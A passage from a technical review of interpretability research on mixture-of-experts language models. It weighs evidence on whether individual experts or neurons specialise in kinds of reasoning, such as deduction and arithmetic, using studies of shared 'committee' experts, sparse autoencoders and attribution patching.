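Zhang and colleagues tested RICE on three models that handle images, using six benchmarks for each. The models scored lower with RICE than without it in 12 of the 18 cases, higher in five and the same in one. All three did worse on MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures, and Qwen3-VL fell from 81.9% to 76.5%.

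None of the three groups tested DeepSeek-R1 with the original two experts, and each had an interest in its own method performing better, so they had little incentive to tune a competing method well. Their results don't refute the original finding for DeepSeek-R1. The strongest evidence against that finding is still the 16-sample test in the original paper's appendix.

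## The case that one shared group of experts does most of the reasoning

Another view is that a small group of experts runs on almost every input and does the reasoning, whatever kind it is, while the remaining experts add specialised knowledge when the subject requires it. If this is right, deduction and arithmetic use largely the same experts. Yan Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, call the group a "standing committee". They compare subjects such as mathematics and law rather than kinds of reasoning, so their evidence bears on the question only indirectly.

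### How an expert joins the committee

The team studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. OLMoE runs eight of 64 experts per token in each layer, DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six of 64 plus two shared experts, and Qwen3 runs eight of 128. The inputs came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which the team sorted into nine domains.

For each question $x$, they recorded the probability $p_i(x)$ that the router gave each expert $i$ at the last token. They then averaged over the questions $D_\tau$ in a domain $\tau$:

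$$c_{i,\tau} = \frac{1}{|D_\tau|} \sum_{x \in D_\tau} p_i(x)$$

Unlike a count of selections, this average reflects how much weight an expert receives.

In every layer, the team ranked the experts separately for each domain. To be a candidate for the committee, an expert had to rank in the top eight (six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite) in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine. The team then calculated the mean and variance of each candidate's rank, and dropped any candidate that another one matched or beat on both. Suppose expert A has a mean rank of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5, B has 3 and 0.2, and C has 4 and 1. The team would drop C because A is better on both measures, but keep A and B because A ranks higher and B varies less.

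The committees had one to five members and took up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight. In layer 33 of Qwen3, five of the 128 experts received 67%. The committees were small partly because of the selection rule. In the first layer of OLMoE, one expert ranked first in all nine domains, which eliminated every other candidate, even any that came second every time. Membership also depended on the settings. When the team lowered the number of experts per token in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained on the committee. At 12 or 16 experts per token, fewer than 30% remained.

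### Overlap between subjects

The overlap figures don't depend on that rule. They are Jaccard similarities between two domains' full top-eight or top-six lists, meaning the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a layer's top four experts are 3, 17, 40 and 52 for mathematics and 3, 17, 40 and 61 for law, the lists share three of five distinct experts, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. For two lists of eight with $m$ experts in common, it is $m/(16-m)$.

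The overall average was 0.874 for OLMoE and 0.867 for each of the other two models. In Qwen3, this means that two domains typically share about 7.4 of their eight experts, whereas two random lists would share half an expert on average. The lowest value for Qwen3 was 0.53, which corresponds to about 5.5 shared experts, still far more than chance. This value must itself be an average, probably over the pairs of domains in one layer, because a single pair of lists would give 0.45 with five shared experts and 0.60 with six.

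Yan Wang and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. It was 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3, and they conclude that a few experts dominate more when the pool is larger. The fraction of experts each model selects explains most of the difference. If a Qwen3 layer always divided its weight equally among the same eight of its 128 experts, its Gini coefficient would be 1 − 8/128 = 0.94. The same calculation gives 0.88 for OLMoE, which selects eight of 64, and 0.91 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six of 64.

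Three older models provide weaker support. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, found that "general" experts account for most activations in sentiment analysis, MMLU and school mathematics. But they count an expert as general if the router uses it about equally in every domain. Many experts could fit that definition, so the general experts need not be a small group.

### What the last token hides

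A standard MMLU prompt ends with the answer options and the word "Answer:", so the model's next step is to output a letter, whatever the subject. Some of the overlap may come from this shared format.

Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the end of a prompt can mislead. GPT-OSS-20B used nearly identical experts in its deeper layers when reading a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once it began to answer the exam question. The team then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. This raised the model's prediction loss by less than 10% on prompts, but substantially on text that included responses. Xi Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's answers all open in a similar way and that the model already prepares for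 this opening at the end of the prompt. They saw no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, a model without reasoning training, so the effect may not occur in all three models with committees.

Datasets share experts less when measured over generated text, at least in Qwen3. In *DBES*, Jing Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted how often models selected each expert across all the tokens they generated for nine datasets. They then compared the datasets by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two datasets use the experts in the same proportions and 0 if they have no expert in common. A dataset's average similarity to the others was between 0.36 and 0.56 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B, and between 0.60 and 0.78 for DeepSeek-R1. These numbers are not comparable with Jaccard values, and legal or medical vocabulary probably explains some of the difference between datasets. Still, a single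 core for all subjects looks less likely in Qwen3 from these results than from the last-token figures.

Yan Wang and colleagues tested whether the committees appear only with multiple-choice questions. They applied the same procedure to DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of ordinary web text in ten languages, which they grouped into four sets. Committees of one to four experts appeared again, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight, and the team concludes that the committees do not depend on the multiple-choice format.

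However, only eight of the 28 members of the web-text committees, across the 14 layers the team lists, are also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. About one would match by chance, so there is some overlap. The strict membership rule may hide more of it, and the change of language may have reduced it. Still, the check shows that a few experts dominate in each kind of text, whereas the view that one shared group does most of the reasoning is right only if largely the same few dominate in both.

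### Does the committee control reasoning?

The claim that the committee acts as a "reasoning controller" is based on a case study of individual words. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "Suppose", "Which" and "What", along with question marks, repeatedly activated the same subset of committee members in at least three domains. The words "the", "a" and "in" did too. An expert that runs on nearly everything will also run on "Suppose", and "Which" can introduce a question whether or not answering it takes any reasoning. This association between words and routing does not distinguish an expert that reasons from one that handles grammar or the layout of a question.

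The team also ran an ablation, disabling the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaling the remaining weights and testing the model on MMLU. The table gives their results for three of the 11 layers, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Layer with committee disabled | Correct | No answer | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 3% | 40% |
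| 2 | 12% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 36% | 14% |
| 26 | 3% | 38% | 5% |

A loss of reasoning alone would not explain a score of 5% on MMLU. The questions have four options, so a model that could no longer reason but still picked a letter would be right about 25% of the time. The damaged model may, for example, have produced text that the scoring counted as a wrong answer.

The experiment also lacks a random-expert baseline, as the team acknowledges. The committee in layer 10 is a single expert, and it would be remarkable if removing it alone lowered the model's score by 30 points. Work on other models suggests that removing experts has smaller effects. Engmann and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, the average loss rose by less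 than 0.083 nats, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct next token by at most about 8%. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, found that masking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+ lowered its MMLU-Pro score by only about 11 points. The ablation in DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore gives little reason to think that the committee does the reasoning.

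### Shared experts and factual recall

Some models have a common group by design, their shared experts. Junzhuo Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, asked what these experts add. They scored an expert by how much its output raises the probability of the correct next word. If $u$ is the running vector before the expert's output $v$ is added, and $g$ is the router's weight for the expert, the score is

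$$I = \log p(\text{correct word} \mid u + g v) - \log p(\text{correct word} \mid u).$$

The model had to complete factual sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is the city of". Junzhuo Li and colleagues propose a "basic-refinement" division in which shared experts identify the sentence as being about a country and its capital, and routed experts then retrieve "Ottawa". To test how far each group depends on the other, they ran Qwen1.5-MoE with only some of its experts. The table shows the share of prompts for which the correct word was among the model's ten most probable.

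| Experts running | Correct word in top ten |
|---|---|
| Shared and four routed (normal) | 85% |
| Shared and the top routed expert | 82% |
| Shared and the second-ranked routed expert | 4% |
| Shared only | 3% |
| Top routed expert only | 0% |

The shared experts can do almost nothing alone, and replacing the router's first choice of expert with its second cuts recall from 82% to 4%. These results fit the proposed division, but they would also fit any other arrangement in which the shared and routed experts depend on each other. The claim that the shared experts do the recognising is an interpretation of examples like the Canadian one.

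Some routed experts are also fairly general. Expert 59 in layer 20 was among the five selected most often for birthplaces, capitals and national languages, though not for the colours of fruit or the categories of objects. Disabling the ten experts selected most often for capitals lowered the model's score on capitals from 0.71 to 0.40, but doing the same for languages lowered the languages score only from 0.94 to 0.92. (The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.) All of these tasks test recall, so the study does not show whether shared experts have a special role in reasoning.

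### *Mixture of Parrots* and what followed

An older finding makes it plausible that specialised experts mostly store knowledge. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small MoE and dense models on two artificial tasks. The first was to memorise a phone book of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The largest book a model could learn depended on its total number of parameters, so adding experts helped as much as enlarging a dense model. The second was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50. Adding experts helped little with this task, and performance followed the number of active parameters, those that run for each token. In larger models trained on about 65 billion tokens of text, adding experts similarly helped more with general knowledge than with mathematics and common sense.

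Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model below a certain width (the length of a token's vector) cannot decide whether two points are connected through a single intermediate point, however many experts it has. Attention must first gather the information about the connections into one token's vector, and a narrow vector cannot hold it. Adding experts while keeping the total number of parameters fixed makes the vector narrower. With 64 experts, it can be only about an eighth as wide as in a dense model of the same total size. The bottleneck is in attention, before any expert runs, so the proof does not show how experts divide their work.

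In the experiments, every MoE model ran two experts per token, and active parameters increased only when the whole model became wider. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active per token, so active parameters could increase without widening the model. Adding experts steadily improved scores on trivia questions, but beyond a certain number it could lower scores on school mathematics. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation scored higher on reasoning tasks. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed the difference between trivia and mathematics.

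Part of the decline in mathematics may come from too little data. Reasoning performance was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, and adding experts while keeping the same 125 billion tokens lowers that ratio. The line between memory and reasoning is also less clear than the results suggest. *Mixture of Parrots* classifies HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, as reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as memorisation.

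Both studies are consistent with the idea that reasoning depends on computation that every token receives, while knowledge is spread over many experts that rarely run. But neither study recorded which experts ran during reasoning. The results would look the same if reasoning used a different set of experts at each step, as long as enough of them ran at once.

### How a shared group could coexist with step experts

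The MMLU study compared subjects just before the answer, while Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, who found experts associated with planning and execution, compared moments within a solution. A router could choose almost the same experts for law and mathematics just before the answer and still switch experts when the model moves from a plan to a calculation.

The two methods are also built to find different experts. The committee rule favors experts whose rank hardly changes, while the step-role ranking favors those whose use rises in one role. An expert that runs on every token cannot be on a role list because its use cannot rise. If the same three experts took three of the eight places in a Qwen3 layer on nearly every token, the experts in the other five places could still change with the step. Disabling the three might then harm all reasoning, while disabling some of the others might affect only planning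 or only calculation. Both studies used Qwen3-30B-A3B, so researchers could test this by computing the committee from reasoning traces and comparing its members with the role lists.

An expert that is always active may still do different work on different inputs. In one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the most important neurons within an expert overlapped by 68–81% between two samples from the same domain, but by 19–37% between samples from different domains.

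## The case that experts hold narrow operations or mixed bundles of features

Categories such as "deduction" and "planning" may not match what individual experts do. In one version of this view, an expert does a single small job, such as closing the brackets in a formula, and many such experts together produce arithmetic. In another, an expert handles several unrelated things, such as herbs and spices along with instructions in the programming language C. Both versions have supporting evidence from 2026, some of it from the same model. The studies examined what experts do on general text and did not compare kinds of reasoning, so they provide only indirect evidence about deduction, arithmetic and planning.

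### A job description for every expert

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model write a short description of every expert in 14 layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They first ran the models on two million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, in snippets of 32 tokens. A selected expert doesn't necessarily do much, because its output may be close to zero. The team therefore measured how much expert $e$ adds to the residual stream at each token,

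$$g_e \,\lVert E_e(h) \rVert,$$

which is the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. For each expert they kept the 40 snippets with the highest peaks. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read 20 of these, together with the three tokens that the expert's output favoured most at each peak, and described the expert in three to 12 words.

To check a description, the team gave it to Gemini with ten of the expert's remaining snippets and ten from other experts in the same layer, and asked which snippets matched it. Most descriptions reached an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9.

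Many of the descriptions are specific. Expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Another OLMoE expert supplies the vocabulary of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. In layer 24 of Qwen3, separate experts have descriptions that mention multiplication and minus signs in algebra, digits in arithmetic word problems, and conditions and comparisons in code. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than specialists in a whole subject.

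One of their failures is at least as relevant to reasoning. Gemini described expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3 as handling connecting words in philosophical, legal or logical propositions, but this description scored only 0.30. When the team read the snippets, they found that the expert responded to explanations, hypothetical cases and general truths on any topic. Gemini had focused on a few famous names, such as Socrates and Murphy's Law. An expert for explanations is much broader than one for closing brackets, so even in this study the experts vary in breadth.

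In a second check, on new sentences, Gemini wrote 20 test cases from the description alone for each of ten experts in three OLMoE layers. In one case, "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for idioms should run at the last "the" and raise the probability of "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer, or among the eight largest. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the expert stayed idle in 80% of cases, which is no better than chance, since the average OLMoE expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens. The stronger evidence is that the experts ran consistently on their own sentences. The team calls the test causal, although it removed no experts and measured only each one's direct contribution to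 the output.

Herbst and colleagues also probed the experts for 58 concepts, such as verbs, superscripts and function calls. In MoE models a single neuron often identified a concept nearly as well as 64 neurons did, while dense models needed more neurons and still did worse. The comparison favours the MoE models somewhat, because the team picked the best expert in the whole model for each concept. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, whereas a dense model has only one network per layer. The team also tested each expert only on tokens routed to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

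### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The other two studies describe experts indirectly, by first breaking the model's activity into small pieces, called features, and then examining which features belong to which expert.

A model represents far more features than its vectors have numbers. It does this through superposition, in which each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little confusion as long as only a few features are active at once, but it means that one number in the vector is usually used to represent many unrelated features.

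Researchers try to undo this packing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Because the network can use only a few entries for each token, each entry tends to come to represent one recognisable pattern, called a feature. A language model then reads passages where the feature is active and describes it in a phrase, such as "Polynomial long division".

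The method needs no list of categories in advance, which makes it useful for asking whether the usual categories are the right ones. But the rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and one pattern can be split among several features or hidden inside another.

### Twenty experts for mathematics and reasoning

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs on the output of layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 1,048,576 features each and 100 active at a time. A quarter of the training data consisted of written-out reasoning. The layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, so the strength of an active feature $i$ divides exactly among the eight selected experts:

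$$f_i = b_i + \sum_{e \in S} g_e\, \big(w_i \cdot E_e(h)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for that feature. Suppose one expert has a router weight of 0.2 and its output scores 10 on the feature, so it contributes 2.0. Two others, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, score 1 and 2, so they contribute 0.3 and 0.2. The remaining five contribute nothing. The first expert supplies 2.0 of the total 2.5, or 80%, even though the router gave another expert more weight. Counting how often the router selects each expert would not show this difference.

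The team averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if its share, after rescaling over all 128 experts, was at least 20%. In layer 30, 62.1% of the features had exactly one dominant expert and another 23.0% had two. Two experts seldom dominated the same features, and 40.5% of pairs had none in common. Part of this division may come from the SAE itself. If each expert's output has a distinctive direction, an SAE trained on the sum of these outputs could learn features that mainly indicate which expert ran.

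GPT-5.5 described up to 2,000 features per expert, named each expert from the most frequent words in those descriptions, and sorted the 128 names into 11 domains. Computing had 28 experts, text form (such as punctuation and layout) had 21, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. The table paraphrases some of the names closest to kinds of reasoning.

| Expert in layer 30 | Speciality | Domain |
|---|---|---|
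| 76 | Mathematical notation, arithmetic and algebra | Mathematics and reasoning |
| 60 | Whole-number arithmetic and notation for algorithms | Computing |
| 99 | Sums of money and price calculations | Commerce |
| 27 | Boolean operators in code and formal logic | Mathematics and reasoning |
| 42 | Conditional reasoning and self-correction | Mathematics and reasoning |
| 30 | Reasoning through problems and explaining solutions | Mathematics and reasoning |
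| 123 | Causal reasoning about quantities in science | Applied science |

Arithmetic appears in three domains, and no expert has planning in its name. Expert 42's name combines an inference type with a step role. Since these names summarise word counts, expert 42 might only respond to words like "if" and "wait".

The team checked four experts more closely by asking GPT-5.5 whether each feature fitted the expert's theme. In expert 76, 59.1% of the features concerned arithmetic or polynomials, compared with 6.7% in a random sample from the other 127 experts. This expert 76 is a different network from the one in layer 24 with the explanations. In the geometry expert, 78.1% of the features fitted the theme, and in the Java expert 86.7% did, compared with about 2% in the random sample for each.

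The 6.7% deserves attention, because it applies to so many experts. Counting every expert equally, the share of the layer's arithmetic and polynomial features that expert 76 dominates is roughly

$$\frac{59.1}{59.1 + 127 \times 6.7} \approx 0.065,$$

or about one in 15. Some of the 6.7% may be mistakes by GPT-5.5, but the layer appears to have no single home for arithmetic. For Java, the same calculation gives about one in four.

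Some experts do not fit the description of a narrow operation. GPT-5.5 named expert 72 for coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness, expert 3 for Christian theology and role-playing games, and expert 111 for competitive programming in Python and *Star Wars*. There may be more of these mixed experts than the names show, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to keep each name to nine words at most and to drop the lighter themes when they did not all fit.

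### Experts as mixed bundles

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that experts typically hold mixed bundles of features. They point out that text contains far more fine-grained subjects and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. Under their superposed specialisation hypothesis, the subjects and constructions that share an expert are mostly unrelated. This hypothesis extends superposition from the numbers in a vector to whole experts.

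The argument from interference is that when two features share an expert and are active on the same token, the expert has to process them together and can mix up the results. Features for herbs and for C code are rarely active on the same token, so one expert can hold the machinery for both and use whichever the token requires. Two cookery features would interfere much more often. Sending dissimilar material to the same expert can therefore reduce interference. However, related tasks can use the same weights, which is a reason to group them instead, and the argument does not show which consideration is stronger.

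The other argument comes from load balancing. Balancing within micro-batches pushes the router to spread each domain over all the experts, so every expert receives some tokens from every domain. Qiu and colleagues found that this weakens experts' preferences. Qwen3 balances over the whole training batch, so on this argument its experts should be less mixed than those of many other models. But balancing does not by itself produce a mixed bundle of features, because an expert can do the same job in different domains. An expert that closes brackets, for example, would receive tokens from both code and medicine.

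To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 15 of OLMoE. The router selects an expert when that expert's score exceeds a threshold set by the competing experts. They estimated how much each feature raises an expert's score relative to that threshold, and looked for features that do so mainly on tokens routed to that expert. They took the top 20 features for each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

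If every expert had a single coherent domain, they reasoned, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 11.3 clusters in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. Dealing 20 features at random into 50 clusters of equal size would fill

$$50\left(1 - 0.98^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

of them. The team concludes that experts have some thematic coherence but cover many unrelated subjects.

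Expert 2 in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B is an example of an expert that holds a mixed bundle of features. It responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and mathematical notation, to the endings of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

Lasy and colleagues also developed a way to describe such experts. For each of an expert's 45 most predictive features, they show a language model passages in which the feature was active and the router selected the expert, and passages in which the router did not select it. The resulting descriptions predicted whether the expert runs in a new passage with a mean F1 of 0.49 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 on OLMoE. A list of the 100 tokens that most often occur with the expert scored 0.30 and 0.34. The descriptions have an advantage over the labels in *The Expert Strikes Back*, which are limited to 12 words, because a longer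 description has more ways to match a passage. But they also scored higher on GPT-OSS-20B than descriptions without that limit from a language model that saw ordinary passages and no features, by 0.49 to 0.42.

### Why the two versions disagree

The choice of model cannot be the whole explanation, because both the LaTeX expert with its perfect score and the average of 10.8 clusters come from layer 15 of OLMoE. It may explain part of the gap between the two SAE studies. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer to Qwen3's 128, so each expert has more to cover. Herbst and colleagues also found that their descriptions worked best in Qwen3, which uses the smallest fraction of its experts per token. The stage of training may matter too. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* introduces a Semantic Specialization Index, which uses SAEs to measure how specialised experts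 are in meaning. Specialisation on this index rose and fell during training, and it did not keep growing as the models improved.

Experts do different things at different depths, but this does not explain the disagreement. In early layers, many descriptions are about pieces of words, while experts for subject matter and formatting appear later. Zhuo and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of dominance at all three depths, although they named experts only in layer 30. The cluster counts cover only the deepest layer tested in each model, so they do not show whether experts in earlier layers are equally mixed.

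A more important difference is which of an expert's tokens the researchers examined. The average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000 of two million tokens, and *The Expert Strikes Back* bases its description on the 40 snippets with the highest peaks. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE and tested it on ordinary selections, the mean F1 was only 0.31, and 19% of the descriptions scored zero. The later test was also harder. Saying that every snippet fits would score 0.67 in the original test, where half the snippets belong to the expert, but 0.26 in the later one, where 15% do. An expert could well have a clear speciality at its peaks but process a mix of unrelated tokens otherwise.

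The SAE studies also attach features to experts in different ways. *RouterInterp* uses features of the input that predict selection, while *SAE Interprets MoE* uses features of the output that the expert produces. An expert's input and output features can differ widely. Herbst and colleagues scored how far an expert departs from the average of its layer, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Across 5,000 small groups of tokens, the LaTeX expert scored 0.065 for what it receives and 0.349 for what it promotes. It receives many kinds of tokens but promotes a few closing symbols. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that look alike or tokens that need the same processing. If experts group tokens by processing, some of the mixed bundles in their study could be single operations with varied inputs.

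In the toy models of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), which had ten experts each, experts that gave more features their own clean representation generally ran less often on arbitrary inputs, and much more often when those features were present. Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert can represent features cleanly and still receive unrelated inputs.

Two details of how *RouterInterp* selects features could make experts look more mixed than they are. First, it assigns each feature to at most one expert. If four experts respond to digits, the digit feature is assigned to only one of them, and the other three are described by less typical features. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, by contrast, up to four experts can dominate the same feature. Second, *RouterInterp* takes its features from before the layer's attention step, while the router reads the vector after it, so the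 features miss any context that attention adds.

Finally, an expert can look specialised on one measure of coherence and mixed on the other. Zhuo's team reports the share of an expert's features that fit its main theme, whereas a count of clusters doesn't show how unevenly the features are spread. If ten features fall in one cluster and ten more each fall in a cluster of their own, the count is 11, although half of the features have a common theme. Expert 76, with 59.1% of its features on theme, would have about 12 of 20 in one cluster, and the other eight could each fall in a different cluster, for a count of nine. The benchmark of 16.6 is probably also too high, because real clusters differ in size, so random features would fill fewer of them.

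The results suggest that many experts combine one main theme with many less common kinds of work, in varying proportions. The disagreement seems to come mostly from the measures used and the moments chosen. Counting clusters among the features that each Qwen3 expert dominates, and reporting the share of features in the largest cluster, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### What each version predicts for ablation

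If experts perform narrow operations, removing one should cause a small deficit that matches its operation. Removing expert 76 in layer 30 might cause Qwen3 to make more mistakes in polynomial division, while removing expert 99 would affect sums of money more. Arithmetic as a whole would fail only if many such experts were removed, probably across many layers. In an experiment by Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, Qwen3 still solved the battalion problem with 30 execution experts suppressed but broke down with 100, which is compatible with this prediction. Zhuo and colleagues predict that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates, but they did not test this.

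If experts are mixed bundles, removing one should cause several unrelated deficits. For example, removing expert 2 from layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B should make the model do worse on text about injuries, on code and on electronics. A study that tested only deduction and arithmetic would miss most of this damage and might report a small, puzzling effect on one of them. Detecting a bundle therefore requires testing abilities other than reasoning.

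Removing experts in groups, the usual way to get a visible effect, makes it hard to tell whether each expert holds a narrow operation or a mixed bundle of features. Suppose 30 experts hold ten features each, one related to arithmetic and nine to other things. Removing all 30 takes out 30 arithmetic features and 270 others, but the others are spread over so many subjects that performance may not drop much on any other test. The model would appear to have lost only arithmetic, although none of the 30 experts specialises in it.

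## The case that kinds of reasoning separate among neurons, or among experts trained to divide them

A model could divide reasoning into kinds without giving each kind its own experts. An expert contains hundreds of neurons, and the neurons for arithmetic might be scattered over many experts, next to neurons that do other work. Part of the division might also occur in the attention step, which comes before the experts in every layer. The evidence for such a division is good in broad domains, such as language and social reasoning, but much weaker in deduction and arithmetic.

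### Forty-six tasks in pairs

Han and colleagues based their comparison of 46 tasks on neuroscience. Brain imaging suggests that people use one network of regions for language, another for thinking about other people's minds and a third for predicting how objects behave. Mathematics, logic and computer code all engage a fourth, the "multiple demand" network. Han and colleagues asked whether language models have the same four divisions, so they grouped arithmetic, logic and code from the start as a single domain, formal reasoning.

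Twenty of the tasks cover formal reasoning (nine in arithmetic, four in logic, and seven in code and simple algorithms), eight cover language, nine cover physical reasoning, and nine cover social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the answer.

| Domain | Original problem | Alternative problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The keys on the table … | The key on the table … | are / is |
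| Formal reasoning | 132 − 129 = | 130 − 129 = | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | A flashlight shines on rough charcoal | A flashlight shines on a steel knife blade | absorbs / reflects |
| Social reasoning | Ali just won the competition | Ali just lost the competition | joyful / sad |

The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters. They answered without a reasoning trace, and none of the tasks involved planning a solution. The team included a task for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25%.

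### Attribution patching

A neuron here is one number in the middle of a feed-forward network, between its two weight matrices. The direct way to find out whether a neuron matters would be to run the model on the original problem, replace that neuron's value with its value from the alternative problem, and see how far the answer shifts. The models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons, so this would take millions of runs per problem. Attribution patching estimates all the shifts together:

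$$A_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of neuron $i$, and $L$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. The derivative is the rate at which that preference changes with the neuron's value. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the derivative is 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1, so swapping its value should move the preference between "are" and "is" by about 1. A neuron scores 0 if its value differs between the two sentences but has no influence on the verb.

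A neuron with the same value in both versions also scores 0, however much the answer depends on it. For example, 132 − 129 and 130 − 129 are both subtractions, so a neuron that signals "subtract" would probably have about the same value in each, and the method would miss it. The highest-scoring neurons are those that carry the detail that differs between the two problems, such as the size of the first number.

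### Overlap and damage

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They compared tasks by the Jaccard similarity of these sets, which averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two in different domains. At those averages, two sets of equal size would share about 23% and 6% of their neurons. Same-domain tasks overlapped more in all six models.

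Two random sets would share only 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains share many more top neurons than expected by chance. Part of this overlap arises because the top neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers. The separation between domains is clear only among the most important neurons. When the sets were widened to the top 5% of neurons, the similarities were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

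The team then tested whether the neurons for one task affect another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced the values of the first task's top neurons with the values those neurons have on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5% when they were in different domains. The cross-domain loss serves as a baseline because the team replaced the values of the same number of neurons in both cases.

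Some domains separated more cleanly than others. Replacing language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Replacing social reasoning neurons lowered it by 7.9% on other social reasoning tasks and by 2.0% on tasks in other domains, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The losses are large partly because the replacement values are evidence for the wrong answer. On Qwen2.5-32B, the team also tried two replacements without such evidence. The table gives the results for neurons chosen on formal tasks.

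| Replacement value | Loss on other formal tasks | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| From the alternative problem | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| The neuron's average | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| Zero | 6.2% | 0.7% |

The pattern still holds, with losses about 9 to 13 times as large within the domain as outside it. But simply removing the neurons, which is the fairer comparison with studies that remove experts, lowers the model's score by 6 to 8 points.

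In one example, the team set the top 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons for a domain to zero and asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept indoors. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. This result has the form of a double dissociation, but it comes from a single question.

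Han and colleagues suggest that the division prevents interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel can require deduction about the suspects, a guess at their motives and some idea of how a bullet travels. If the same neurons did all of this at once, the results could get mixed up, and training on one kind of problem could damage what the model had learned about another. Lasy and colleagues similarly propose that features share an expert if they are rarely active together. Deduction and arithmetic often occur in the same sentence, so the argument gives some reason to expect them to separate as well. But they may have enough in common to benefit from sharing neurons, and Han and colleagues did not test their explanation.

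### Is it the reasoning or the vocabulary?

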